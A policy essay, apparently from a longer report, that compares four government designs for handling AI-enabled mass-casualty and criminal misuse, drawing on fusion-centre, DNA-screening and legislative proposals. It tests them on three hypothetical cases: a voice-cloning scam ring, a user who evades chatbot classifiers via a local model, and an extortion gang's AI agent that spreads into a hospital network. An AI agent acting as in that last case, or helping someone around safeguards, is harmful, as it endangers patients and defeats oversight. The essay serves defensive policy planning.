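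### Where the comparison with weapons weakens

A gas centrifuge has few uses, so officials can control it without troubling many people. A chatbot may write fake invoices for one customer and help another with vaccine research, and a government that withdraws the model takes it away from both. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take down Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, along with Fable 5, its safeguarded version. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts that customers waited 18 days to get them back. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was one narrow way of getting around the safeguards.

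Intelligence services had sources inside the Khan network, but they have no similar access to a stranger's conversation with a chatbot, so the first warning will usually reach a private company. If the user switches to a model on his own computer, the company can't see the conversation either. Companies also employ most of the people who understand the models, and CNAS (2025), an American think tank, describes a government still trying to catch up with them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for passing on new threats, according to Axios.

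Officials could seize the Khan network's centrifuge parts because they were in containers on a ship. A model's weights are a file, and once someone has published or stolen it, nobody can find and delete every copy. Guarding the best models only delays the problem, as Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Helping a novice engineer smallpox takes a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper and more widely available as the technology improves. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less and less uranium. If, for illustration, the first model with this ability costs $100 million to train and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, then after five years it is about $400,000, which a cult as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could easily afford.

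Hacking poses a different problem because a petty theft and an attack on a power grid can look alike at the start. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that hacking is also profitable, so a large criminal industry keeps improving its methods. Nobody has found a comparable way to make money from biological weapons. A government can therefore assign biological cases to specialists by subject, but it can often assign hacking cases only by their consequences, which investigators may learn late.

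### What a biological attacker still needs

An attacker with perfect instructions still has to obtain materials and make them work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues imagine a loose network of extremists who use freely available models, buy DNA from commercial suppliers and rely on one skilled member to produce and release a virus. They consider information the easiest part. In April 2026 the testing group SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-5.5 outperformed every human expert who took its test of practical virology. Materials are harder to get, and hands-on laboratory skill is the main remaining barrier.

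Experts disagree about how long that barrier will last. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues that assessments of AI overrate written knowledge and underrate practical skill and the work of combining many stages into a usable weapon. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, by contrast, think automation is wearing the barrier down. For example, "cloud laboratories" carry out experiments that clients design online, so the clients need less practical skill.

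Both views favour controls on the physical steps. If skill is the main obstacle, the authorities should watch where people acquire or hire it. If AI is removing that obstacle, checking DNA orders matters even more. A planner who shares Arnold and Mauroni's impatience with nightmare scenarios can also support such checks, since they cost far less than a new agency.

Checks on biological materials are much weaker than those on uranium. Dangerous organisms exist in nature, and most laboratory equipment has ordinary uses. American law does not require every DNA supplier to screen its orders or verify its customers. Suppliers that do screen mostly compare orders with lists of known threats, which may miss a new or altered sequence, and laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require screening based on what a sequence does.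 They also want it to extend customer checks to sales of these machines, and safety rules to cloud laboratories. Suppliers can refuse a dangerous order each time someone places it, even after a developer has published a model and can no longer withhold it.

The research organisation RAND reached a similar view in August 2026. According to Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, RAND recommended nine measures that restrict dangerous information, block access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. Steph Guerra, who led the work, told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. She would give only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most open to misuse. Such limits could slow research, so they should cover as little data as possible.

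### Four designs

A government could mix the following designs, but their weaknesses are easier to see in the pure forms.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | Powers it needs | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agency | Its director, under its own statute | The legislature, through a separate budget | Testing and blocking models; warrants and police records if it also pursues users | It turns away cases that look ordinary at first |
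| Specialist cell inside everyday institutions | The head of the host institution, such as a police force | The host, preferably from ring-fenced money | Mostly the host's existing powers | The host reassigns the specialists in a busy year |
| Shared intake with separate specialist teams | A duty officer routes each report, and the team that accepts it becomes the risk owner | A central fund for the desk and scarce experts; ordinary budgets for the rest | Legal protection for companies that report in good faith; authority to assign disputed cases | Too many reports arrive, or one goes to the wrong team |
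| General resilience with no dedicated track | Hospitals, utilities, DNA suppliers and their usual regulators | Each organisation, with grants for the poorest | Ordinary safety rules, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders | Nobody follows up the person behind a refused order |

Three proposals in the US Congress would create something close to a separate agency: a draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

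*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) relies most openly on the weapons comparison. It proposes that government scientists and security agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they already sort nuclear facilities, and publish the safeguards for each level within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check those safeguards while models were still in development. The paper argues for this because companies now judge the danger of their own products and have a commercial interest in understating it.

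That is a good reason to have examiners. But once a model is stolen, examiners can't inspect every copy the way they can inspect a reactor for as long as it runs. These proposals also regulate developers, so dealing with a customer who seems to be planning an attack would fall outside the regulator's main work. An agency that handled such customers too would need detectives, warrants and access to police files, and the FBI already has most of these.

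A specialist cell avoids this duplication. A national police force might hire six biologists and a dozen security engineers and seat them beside its fraud and cybercrime detectives. The detectives could ask for help without a formal referral, and the specialists could use the force's warrants. But the force might neglect the cell, as many FBI field offices neglected their weapons coordinators.

Shared intake keeps the specialists separate but gives companies, banks and DNA suppliers a single place to report. In a hypothetical example, a shared desk receives 50,000 reports a year, 100 of them about biology. Sorting all the reports at ten minutes each takes about 8,300 hours, or the work of five people, which is roughly the number needed to keep one person on duty day and night. If the staff misroute 2 per cent of the biology reports, two a year go to the wrong team. A biologist could catch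 most of those by rechecking every report that mentions a pathogen or laboratory equipment.

Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this desk. The nearest American plan is the information-sharing centre in the White House's AI Action Plan. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a single industry such as banking. That suits AI, since one model may have customers in every industry. But the centre would cover threats to AI security and infrastructure, so a company worried about a poisoner or a swindler would still have to find the right police force.

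### Hersman's fusion centre

Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency now at the research group GovAI, wants an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies could exchange secrets. Companies have to build safeguards against threats they mostly imagine, while the officials who know what real weapons programmes are looking for cannot easily tell them. During the Mythos dispute, she writes, the two sides lacked a shared set of facts and improvised the rules. She expects a biological version of that dispute to be harder, because hacking is common and companies have established ways to warn each other about it, but no such channel exists for biological threats.

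The centre would bring together company and government staff with security clearances, in secure rooms with classified computers. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and replies, and new abilities they found in their models. Officials would test models against real intelligence and write versions of their findings that engineers without clearance could read. Both sides would lend staff, share the cost and help govern the centre. Hersman would start with biology and add other subjects later.

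CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* also recommends two-way sharing, but warns that sharing some intelligence would reveal its sources. Hersman accepts that limit and several others. Clearances take a long time and would go only to US citizens. Export control law can make it an offence to share a finding about weapons, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may find it safer to keep quiet. She thinks Congress may have to change the law. Antitrust concerns would also remain, though the centre could reduce them by pooling anonymised data so that companies did not have to exchange it directly.

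Her most important choice is to keep the centre separate from punishment. Officials could not use what companies told them for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and companies would not hand over logs that identify users. These limits would encourage companies to be frank about their models. But the centre might learn that somebody is asking about a pathogen without learning who. The company would have to refer the person to the FBI separately, and someone would have to make sure the investigator also received the centre's technical assessment.

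Shared governance is a weaker part of the plan. The centre would test models made by companies that help run it, and because the results would be secret, outsiders could not tell whether the tests were too lenient. Those companies should have no vote on how the centre tests models or what it concludes.

### The Belfer Center's plan

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose reducing what an attacker could hope to achieve, because a threat of retaliation does little to deter someone who expects to stay unidentified, and checks on DNA orders will not stop a state with its own laboratories. Sewage monitoring and genetic sequencing would detect outbreaks earlier, forensic scientists would trace their origin, and companies in a standing reserve would start making tests, drugs and vaccines at short notice. A multi-year trust fund would pay for the monitoring and release extra money automatically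 in an emergency.

Most of this is an all-hazards approach, because a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident would require the same measures. The prevention part is more specialised. Congress would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre the power to set binding rules for developers, test their models and fine those that broke the rules. Developers, cloud providers and some research institutions would have to report dangerous abilities, failed safeguards and evidence of malicious biological misuse. An "AI Safety Fusion Cell" inside the centre would bring together AI experts, intelligence officers and staff from the energy, defence and health departments.

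This plan has the form of a specialist cell, but its host would be a regulator rather than a police force. The host is the most doubtful part of the plan because the centre is tiny and has no permanent leader, and Congress has not yet imposed any safety requirements on AI models. New rules would also cost companies money, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would partly offset with tax credits and an advantage in bidding for government contracts.

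Deterrence may also fail, since a cult that expects the world to end may not care how well hospitals would cope. But earlier warning and faster vaccines would save lives even if they deterred nobody, so the case for the plan does not depend on deterrence.

The Belfer plan and Hersman's differ on whether the body that receives companies' warnings should also be able to punish them. A company will hesitate to report a weakness to an office that can fine it, but an office without that power learns only what companies choose to report. As a compromise, legislators could add a rule to either plan that fines companies for concealing an incident but never merely for reporting one on time.

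### Resilience without a dedicated track

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for spreading defences across society rather than trying to keep dangerous AI out of circulation. Such defences, they argue, work no matter who built the attacker's model. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a government enforcing a ban would have to restrict more and more publishing and research. A single breakthrough in cheap training could still defeat the ban.

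Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. For years, free programs have found software flaws far faster than any person could. Defenders had better access to their own systems, so they used the same programs to find and fix flaws, and the internet survived without a ban on the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were painful, when teenagers could knock major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They want experts to attack these systems with AI's help and report the flaws, and they want organizations well beyond the technology industry to pay rewards for such reports.

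The analogy is weaker for biology, because a software company can repair millions of computers in a week, but getting a new vaccine to a population takes longer. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that biology needs its own measures, and propose better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts look for gaps. Specialists have to run all of these, so their version of general resilience already includes parts of a mass-casualty track.

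It is also compatible with an investigative unit. It defines "extraordinary" interventions as those that act before any harm is evident, restrict people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal process of government. A detective who gets a warrant to search a suspect's garage does none of these things. Its objections apply much more to a licensing agency for models than to a team that pursues dangerous people.

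The main practical objection to resilience is that it requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to do their jobs well at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan raise this objection themselves, and concede that the US government is bad at such coordination. A president can order a company to withdraw a model in an afternoon, but has no similar way to make every hospital keep good backups.

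It is also hard to tell whether a country has become resilient enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring how exposed a country is, how well it could respond to an attack, and what it is doing to reduce future risk. For biological attacks, the indicators include hospital capacity, medical stockpiles and the screening of DNA orders. A trial on Australia found room for improvement in stockpiles and screening, but without an agreed target it could not establish whether the country's overall level was adequate. Such an assessment could help a health ministry decide what to buy next, but not whether it could safely do without a dedicated team.

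### A scam ring

In the first of three hypothetical cases, a dozen people use chatbots and cloned voices to steal $1,500 from each of 2,000 victims, $3 million in all. An AI company notices a group of accounts that keep writing the same plea for money.

A separate agency for mass-casualty threats would turn away a company reporting a voice-cloning fraud ring, and the ring could keep moving the money while the agency decided. An agency responsible for every misuse of AI would accept the case, along with so many similar ones that it would have little time for anything else. In a police force with a specialist cell, fraud detectives would start work at once and might only ask the specialists which program had cloned the voices.

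A shared desk would add a few hours before the same detectives got the case, but its staff might notice that a second AI company and a bank had reported the same people. With general resilience alone, banks would hold suspicious payments and AI companies would close accounts, which would save much of the money. However, the ring could then move to another chatbot, and the police might take weeks to connect victims in different cities.

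### A user with a pathogen

A man who says he is a graduate student spends three weeks asking a chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Classifiers block the answers and the company bans him, so he carries on with an open model on his own computer. A month later, a DNA supplier refuses his order. He then buys second-hand laboratory equipment from a dealer who knows none of this. He may be planning an attack or may be a real student with poor judgement.

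A regulator like those in the three congressional proposals would probably ask whether the chatbot's safeguards had worked, find that they had, and close the case. An agency with its own investigators would do much better if the company and the DNA supplier both knew to call it. Hersman's centre could warn other AI companies about the pattern of questions but would not have the man's name.

A specialist cell would suit this case if it belonged to a national police force. If each regional force had its own, one cell might have the chatbot company's report while police in another region knew about the DNA order. A similar split between prefectures slowed the Aum investigation.

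A shared desk would receive both the ban and the refused order, and a biologist there could see that they were connected. An investigator could then call the university to ask whether it had such a student. If his supervisor could explain the work, the matter might end there. If not, the team could keep the case open. The desk would still lose track of him if the supplier refused the order and told nobody, so the law that requires screening should also require suppliers to report serious refusals.

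With no dedicated track, the supplier's refusal might be the only obstacle he met. He could try other suppliers until he found a careless one, and it would be nobody's job to identify him. If he succeeded, sewage monitoring and stocks of medicine could greatly reduce deaths, but only after the first people had fallen ill.

### An extortion that reaches a hospital

On a Monday, an extortion gang uses an AI agent to break into a payroll company and demands $400,000. The agent finds passwords for the company's clients and on Wednesday enters a network of 12 hospitals, which the gang may not have chosen as a target. By Thursday, doctors cannot see test results and ambulances are taking patients elsewhere.

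| Design | Monday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agency | Turns the case away as ordinary extortion | Hears nothing | Takes over and has to learn what the police already know |
| Specialist cell | Cybercrime detectives open the case | A detective asks the cell for help | The same people continue, but cannot help 12 hospitals at once |
| Shared intake | The desk sends the case to cybercrime detectives, who warn the company's clients | The specialist team joins when a hospital reports an intruder | Detectives pursue the gang while specialists help the hospitals |
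| General resilience | The company restores its files or pays | Well-defended hospitals keep the intruder out | The others work on paper while local police look for the gang |

A separate agency loses three days here because it decides whether to take a case by how serious it looks at the start. The agency could take every extortion case, but then it would become a second cybercrime police force. A rule based on the gang's intentions would also fail, because a gang that wants only money can still shut down an intensive care unit.

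Shared intake works well if its rules specify in advance what brings in the specialists, such as any sign of an intruder in a hospital, water company or power grid. The rules should also specify who is responsible for managing the risk once two teams are involved. Otherwise, the detectives might want to leave the intruder's connection open to trace it while the hospital specialists want to cut it off at once, and arguing over this could use up the time that shared intake had saved.

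The desk also depends on the payroll company to report the break-in. An embarrassed company may pay on Monday night and tell nobody. The police and the specialists would then first hear of the gang from the hospitals, whichever design the government had chosen. The patients' safety would depend on whether the hospital staff had practised working without computers.
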